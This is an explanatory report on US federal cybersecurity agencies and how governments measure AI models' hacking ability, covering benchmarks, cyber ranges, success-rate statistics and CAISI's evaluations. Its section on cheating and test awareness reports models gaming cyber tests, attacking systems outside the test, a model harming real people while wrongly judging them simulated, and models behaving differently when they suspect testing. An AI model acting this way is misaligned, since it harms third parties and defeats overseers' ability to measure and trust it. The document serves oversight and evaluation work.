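# Government Testing of AI Models and Federal Cybersecurity Oversight in the United States

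## Which federal agencies handle cybersecurity and which test AI models

Several agencies defend computer networks in the United States, each with its own networks to protect and its own legal powers. Testing AI models is a newer federal job. The Commerce Department took it up in 2023, and the National Security Agency (NSA) now has a large part in it. The two jobs overlap because some AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Testing these models gives some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

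A *vulnerability* is a flaw that weakens the security of software, hardware or a network. An *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw, often a short program. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable that exist at the time. *Safeguards* are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers sometimes give government testers a version with weaker safeguards, because testers can't see what a model is able to do when it refuses.

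### Who protects which networks

Federal law separates *national security systems*, the networks that handle classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on, from other federal networks. NSA, which is part of the Defense Department (now styled the Department of War), leads the protection of national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security protects civilian networks. Presidents of both parties have followed this division when assigning AI work. In *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), President Biden told the Secretary of Defense to run a trial of AI for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities in national security systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to run one for civilian government systems. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the same division.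 It gives the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 30 days to prioritize the defense of national security systems, and it assigns civilian networks to Homeland Security's cyber agency.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can give orders, but only to other parts of the government. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue *binding operational directives*, which civilian federal agencies must follow, and does so through CISA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes one directive that requires agencies to deal with devices at the edge of their networks that manufacturers no longer support. CISA mostly advises those outside the federal government, including AI developers. It offers guidance and tools across 16 critical infrastructure sectors to the private companies and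 local governments that run most of the country's power grids, hospitals and banks. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that CISA and NSA published voluntary advice in October 2026 on securing the environments in which developers test models.

NSA has two missions: collecting foreign signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and data, and protecting national security systems. Its director also commands US Cyber Command and serves as "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by an organization that places technical specialists in federal offices. In January 2022, a presidential memorandum, National Security Memorandum 8, gave the National Manager the power to issue binding directives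 for national security systems, modeled on Homeland Security's existing power over civilian networks. NSA works with private companies by agreement, mainly through a center that shares threat information with defense contractors and other firms. In September 2026, the agency was planning five new mission centers, including one for AI and one for cyber operations, with the work to begin in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*.

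Each sector of critical infrastructure also has a federal agency that leads on its risks, and for finance this is the Treasury Department. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection shares threat information with financial firms, encourages them to adopt baseline protections and coordinates the response to incidents. Binding orders to banks come instead from their supervisors, such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an independent bureau inside Treasury. Horizon notes that Treasury had little to do with AI policy before the spring of 2026. The June order then gave it a leading role in a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that extends well beyond finance.

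The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the lead federal agency for investigating computer intrusions, both past intrusions and suspected ongoing ones. It enforces the computer-crime laws through its Cyber Division. With a court's approval it can conduct searches and seizures, but it has no general power to tell a company how to secure a network. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also affects this work. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to cases in which someone uses AI to gain illegal access to a computer, including through AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).

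The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the President on cyber policy and heads a White House office (ONCD) of a few dozen people. ONCD drafts strategy and coordinates agencies so that they work from the same plan, but it cannot order them to change how they run their networks. It can still have considerable influence. ONCD led much of the drafting of the June order, according to Horizon, and agencies must consult it on most of the steps that follow.

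The last two offices on the list are both in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards. It does not police companies, which mostly adopt its guidance voluntarily. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which are legally binding, and companies that ship without a required license face penalties. BIS had long applied its AI controls mainly to chips and chipmaking equipment, but in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. BIS therefore has perhaps the most direct legal power over model developers, although it neither defends networks nor tests models.

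### How AI testing entered government

Federal testing of frontier models grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order rested in part on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the President powers over industry for national defense. It focused on "dual-use foundation models," which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are trained on broad data, are useful in many settings, and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which is sensible for a security test because users can sometimes get around safeguards with prompts, and anyone who has a copy of the model can try to remove them with further training.

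Companies developing such models had to report three kinds of information to the government on an ongoing basis:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its outputs, and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in *red-team* tests, in which testers take the attacker's part and look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

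Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, the third item included the results of any tests a company had run of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits. Commerce was to define the technical conditions that would trigger the duty. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, but a company can count operations before anyone has tested the model, when its hacking ability is still unknown.

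A company had to hand over its test results, but the reporting provisions set no passing score and gave no official the power to hold back a model that did badly.

The White House order also helps separate three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a model can help attackers, which is why the order's list of dangerous abilities includes "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The second is whether the model itself is secure against theft or tampering, which the order's reporting rules on weights address. The third is whether a model acts outside its instructions, which the list addresses by including evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

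These questions need separate answers, because a model's hacking ability does not determine whether it follows its users' instructions or how well its servers are protected from theft. But the risks compound. Hacking ability matters more once a thief has the model's weights, because the thief can remove the safeguards. A model that strays from its instructions can do more damage if it can also break out of the computer it runs on.

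NIST's testing center works mostly on how models could help attackers. A presidential memorandum that accompanied the June 2026 order asks NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies to prevent model theft. Horizon lists this work as joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, stronger data center security, and defenses against *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The October 2026 guidance from CISA and NSA dealt with models that escape developers' test environments, and Johnson calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing those environments.

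The testing center began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023, at the time of an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and placed inside NIST. The institute was small. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts its initial budget at $10 million. The order had already directed NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the institute came to do much of this work. It could not require developers to submit models, so its tests of unreleased models, including one conducted jointly with its British counterpart, depended on the developers' consent.

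Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, which ended the reporting duty. The White House's later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The institute remained, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift "from safety to secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the center was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

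The center kept its testing work when its name changed. NIST lists its duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page under its newest name. The center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behavior. Other duties relate more to trade, such as guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus. Two were about security, namely deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three were getting American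 AI adopted at home, promoting it abroad and tracking competition with China.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 set the direction of policy in this period. The plan called for removing regulations that hold back AI, but according to NIST, Trump also used it to task CAISI, the testing center, with collaborating with leading American developers. The plan recommended a center, led by Homeland Security, CAISI and ONCD, where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI-related cyber threats. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads both documents as treating AI as a national security capability, an economic asset, and a matter of critical infrastructure and international competition. It infers that the administration prefers to govern AI through cybersecurity, procurement and national security policy rather than through regulations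 specific to AI.

That reading fits Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. The order brought NSA into the assessment of models through a classified benchmark, but it let developers decide whether to give the government early access. In 2023, a company above the threshold had to report its red-team results. The 2026 order does not require this, even though models are now far better at hacking.

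### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs executive departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The change covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change statutes or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The President's science and technology adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term for Congress to consider.

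For now the order borrows the definition of AI already in federal law, which Biden also used in 2023. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. But in the AI industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A federal notice about the risks of "SI systems" is therefore about AI in general, and its wording is not evidence that officials think a superintelligent system exists. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

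Governments use the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the old term.

The order also renamed the two federal centers that matter most for testing. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which NIST shortens to CAISSI. NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. Both new names appear in an October 2026 press release on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). NIST's website still lists the center's assessments of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

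## How a model's hacking ability is measured

Evaluators test whether a model could help attackers by giving it hacking tasks on computers they control and recording how many it completes. This kind of structured test is called an *evaluation*. The tasks range from exam questions to attacks on a simulated company network, and the score depends heavily on how much time, money and help the evaluators allow. The US government has classified its main benchmark, so much of the public detail comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023.

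### Kinds of test, from exam questions to simulated attacks

The easiest test to run is a list of questions, often multiple choice, about how networks, software flaws and attacks work. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. A very low score suggests that a model won't be much use to an attacker, but a high score shows only that it knows what is in the textbooks, because the model never has to put that knowledge to use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute began with "chat-based probing" and moved to practical tasks as models improved.

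*Capture-the-flag* puzzles come from hacking contests between people. The evaluator hides a short string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system, and the model must find a weakness in the system to retrieve it. Marking is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, which allows a rough comparison between models and people. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 puzzles, of which 18 are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. But because there are only eight expert puzzles, reliably solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

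A puzzle also has a solution its designer put there, and usually nobody is watching for intruders. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives the lack of realism and of defensive monitoring as reasons the institute stopped relying on adapted public puzzles and began building its own networks. People also post solutions to public puzzles online, where a model may have read them during training.

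Other tests use real flaws in real software. These tests are easiest to score when the software's maker has already fixed the flaw, because evaluators know where it is and what triggering it looks like. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses fixed flaws in web browsers, with all the usual protections switched on. It scores models on 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Publicly available models reached the faulty code for nearly every flaw and could crash the browser engine with some of them, but mostly got little further. An unreleased model got as far as running code of its choice with 18 of 41 flaws. A pass-or-fail test would have given most of the public models a zero and hidden how far they got. Skill with known flaws is useful to attackers because many organizations are slow to install patches, but it doesn't show that a model can find flaws it hasn't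 been told about.

To test whether a model can find unknown flaws, evaluators give it current software and a goal, without planting any flaws. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, has a suite of 226 such challenges called FrontierCyber. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular is reporting them to the software's makers. Solving a challenge is strong evidence of this ability because no one planted the flaw. It is harder to interpret a failure, since the software may contain no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

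Irregular labels its challenges by predicting how difficult they will be, and its predictions were partly wrong for two models. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploitation by giving models an input that already triggers a flaw and having them develop it into a working exploit. Its 898 cases come from real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. It reports that the best models succeeded on a "non-trivial fraction" of cases, even with common defenses enabled. Results depend heavily on which defenses are enabled. In tests by Irregular, GPT-6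 Astra built a working exploit for a common browser, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised page. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

The most realistic tests take place on a *cyber range*, an isolated imitation of a computer network. The model starts with a foothold and must move from machine to machine until it controls the network or reaches protected data. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A range tests whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes over a long attack, which short puzzles don't require.

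When a model gets stuck on a range, the cause is often unclear. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. One model that AISI tested failed a range built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI also treats comparisons based on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles.

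### Getting a model's best performance

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, clear prompts, several attempts and enough computing time. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Evaluators usually limit computing time in *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In English, a token averages a little less than a word.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the token limit matters. For hacking, they used AISI data on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and on the range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. All ten models they compared on the puzzles were still improving at the limit, as were three of the five on the range. The oldest of the five had gotten stuck, and the newest had leveled off near the top.

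Their definition of "still improving" is generous, since a gain of 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling of the budget, here from 25 to 50 million tokens, is enough. They divided that gain by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to express it per tenfold increase, and counted any result of at least one percentage point. The larger pattern doesn't depend on this cutoff. Newer models solved harder puzzles and did so more consistently, and the researchers warn that a small fixed budget can increasingly understate what new models can do. Extra tokens don't help everywhere, though. On one software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 points.

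Every kind of limit favors some models over others. *ExploitBench* points out that a limit in dollars works against models with expensive tokens, and a limit in hours works against models whose provider is slow that day. A limit in tokens doesn't account for price, which varies widely between models. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

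Evaluators also remove safeguards where they can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that running models without their cyber safeguards is standard in this kind of test. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give US government testers models with limited or no guardrails, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The resulting scores describe what someone could do with a stolen model or after getting around its safeguards. An ordinary customer should be able to do much less. This difference nearly disappears with open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

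These tests measure a model working alone, while an *uplift* test measures how much the model helps a person. Evaluators recruit novices, randomly assign them to work with the model or with ordinary internet access only, and give both groups the same tasks. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. This comes closer to what many officials worry about, because a person may help a model that is stuck, or may not know enough to ask it the right questions.

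Uplift tests are slow and need many participants. Suppose 6 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 12 of another 30 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out that the model made no difference. Reports of real attacks can't replace these tests. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords, but nobody knows how the same person would have done without AI. Uplift also becomes less informative as models improve, because once a model can carry out a whole attack, a novice only has to start it.

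### What a success rate means

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, an attacker who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The choice of scoring rule can change the result by a large factor. When McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, they counted a puzzle as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, which guards against lucky successes. A puzzle that a model has a 10% chance of solving on each attempt meets that standard about 8% of the time, but it would meet a standard of one success in five 41% of the time. The stricter rule suits research on trends, but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

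Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that fails for lack of a skill will tend to fail at the same point again. Suppose a model breaks into half of all targets 20% of the time and can never break into the other half. One attempt on a random target succeeds 10% of the time, but ten attempts on it succeed only about 45% of the time. For the cost of one Opus run on AISI's range, an attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a 3% success rate would then give an 88% chance of at least one success. But more runs don't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all. V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than an older Anthropic model that was not the best of its time.

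The probability of completing a multi-step attack is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, if the steps are independent. A model that gets one try at each of 32 such steps, with a 95% chance of completing each, finishes the whole attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 90% per step it finishes about 3% of the time, and at 99% about 72%. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of completed attacks, which is one reason a range can go from unsolved to routinely solved within a generation of models. The calculation is a considerable simplification, because models can often retry a step and some steps are much harder than others.

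Evaluators estimate these rates from few runs, because each run on a range takes hours. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a 95% interval around a proportion, works well with small samples. For an observed rate r in n runs, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

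With r = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, so the true rate could be between about 11% and 60%.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the range in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement because the two intervals overlap widely. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Better evidence came from AISI's industrial range, which the newer version finished three times and no earlier model had finished.

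### Setting a threshold

A *threshold* is a level of ability or computing power that triggers some action, such as a delay, stronger safeguards or a report to the government. A threshold based on hacking ability is closer to what officials care about than the computing-power threshold in Executive Order 14110, but it is subject to all the uncertainty of the tests that measure that ability.

Suppose a regulator wants extra controls on any model that can finish a 32-step range at least half of the time, and tests each model ten times. Any result from two to eight successes leaves a 95% interval that includes 50%. If the regulator acts at five or more successes, it will impose the controls on a model with a true rate of 30% about 15% of the time, and fail to impose them on a model with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. The regulator has to decide which mistake is worse. If it required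 clear proof of danger before imposing controls, it would have to wait for nine successes, whereas if it required clear proof of safety before exempting a model, it would have to impose them after only two.

At $85 each, 100 runs would cost $8,500, a small sum by government standards, and would narrow the interval around a 50% result to between 40% and 60%.

Deciding which success rate matters is harder. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 90% chance of showing no successes in a ten-run test. An attacker who made 300 tries with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Evaluators would need about as many runs to have the same chance of seeing one, at a cost of roughly $25,000. How many tries an attacker gets depends on the target. A bank's security team may notice the second failed attempt, but someone who attacks thousands of badly protected networks can fail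 on nearly all of them and still do damage. The success rate treated as dangerous could therefore reasonably be higher for banks than for small businesses or town governments.

A usable threshold has to specify the task, the defenses on the network, the token budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and whether the safeguards are on. GAO found that there are "no widely accepted evaluation criteria" for the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI, and developers have set their own. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model after it reached "critical" hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra later with the same rating.

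A model can also cross a threshold after release with no change to its weights, once users give it a larger budget or better tools. This is a reason to set thresholds with some margin and to retest models later. AISI found that the best open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so restricting one company's model mainly gives defenders a few months to prepare.

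### Saturated tests and missing defenders

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it. Evaluators can then no longer use it to rank those models or measure how strong they are. No model could complete AISI's expert puzzles before April 2025, but a year later the best model succeeded on 73% of its attempts. Irregular's suite of narrow tasks is close to saturation in two of its three areas, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time.

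AISI usually responds by building a harder test, but doing so fast enough has become difficult. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Although both Astra models succeeded in every finished run, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

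Published conclusions about hacking ability go out of date just as quickly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark released in June, found that frontier systems were "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". Less than six months later, two models had a perfect record on AISI's hardest range. The two tests have different defenses, so the results don't strictly conflict, but an official who relied on the June finding in December would have been badly misled.

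The lack of defenders is a bigger gap in the evidence. The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said in April that it could not tell whether a model that solved the range could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching that network either, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

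Irregular's results suggest that defenses still matter. GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. It improved on its predecessor in almost every area, but only slightly in evasion, where it scored 52% to its predecessor's 51%. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Until evaluators publish results from such ranges, the scores are best read as evidence about networks that nobody monitors closely, which include many real ones.

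### Cheating and suspicion of tests

A model may get the flag without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the scoring software, or attacked machines outside the test. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Undetected cheating inflates a score, unlike poor elicitation, which lowers it.

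To catch cheating, AISI staff manually review the transcripts behind every published result and use a second AI model to flag suspicious actions. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published scores, but it admits that its monitor can miss cases. Asking models afterward whether they cheated doesn't work well, since they did not consistently admit to what they had done and said it was wrong less than half of the time. Monitoring may also become less reliable. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

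Cutting off the internet prevents some of this but makes the tests less realistic, because real attackers are online. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

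Models from more than one company increasingly identify situations as possible tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

A model that suspects it is being tested may hold back and fail at a task it could do. If it breaks into a network without cheating, however, it has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the network. Low scores from a model that often suspects a test are therefore weaker evidence of its ability than high ones, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to use a low score as proof of safety.

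A model's suspicion that it is being tested can shift the results of a behavioral test, such as whether it stays within its instructions, in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task.

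The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from the correct one. The line that peralice added also revealed the purpose of the test, so the two findings may be compatible. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

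Anthropic reports how often its models suspect a test, but cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that outsiders also need to know how that suspicion changes the models' behavior. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of how much behavior changed or in which direction. The criticism is fair, since a reader needs both to correct a score for test awareness.

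A model that believes a situation is fake can still do harm. AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during its cyber test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reconstructions of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as a simulation. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. The company has added a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution to its tests, to see what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules.

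## The Commerce Department's testing center and its evaluations

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It needs no agreement to test most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Most of its published evaluations are of these Chinese models.

### Agreements with five American developers

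The center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the renegotiated terms follow the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, but doesn't specify what changed. On May 5, 2026, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

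The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release and carry out related research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, CAISI compared the Chinese model with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used the three American models through cloud services, so its testers could send them tasks but did not have the weights. When testing ability, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are protections outside the model, such as separate programs that screen requests. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training, which may have lowered their scores.

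In return, developers learn what the government found and can use it to improve their products, though they don't have to. The announcement doesn't mention any certificate for models that do well or any power to delay those that do badly. Still, CAISI's staff run the tests themselves, whereas Executive Order 14110 only required companies to report the results of their own tests. However, a company can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI.

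By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, most of which it never published. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Others may have tested models already released, because the agreements also cover testing after release. NIST gives the total while describing the agreements, so the total may not include the evaluations of the Chinese models.

Other departments take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts CAISI convenes from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence community and the White House science office among the center's partners in developing methods and running evaluations.

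CAISI needs these partners partly because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. A civilian measurement agency also can't be expected to know which attacks a foreign intelligence service is planning, or which flaws in a weapons system would matter most. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, where experts from other departments could presumably use that knowledge. Those tests would need a different technical setup from the cloud connections in the GLM-5.2 report, because classified networks are separate from the public internet.

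### The first reports on Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI's first report, on September 30, 2025, covered R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks.

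In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The results included two cyber benchmarks. CVE-Bench asks a model to exploit publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag puzzles. CAISI listed these success rates:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 (US) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
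| gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (China) | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (China) | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | 26.7% | 16.7% |

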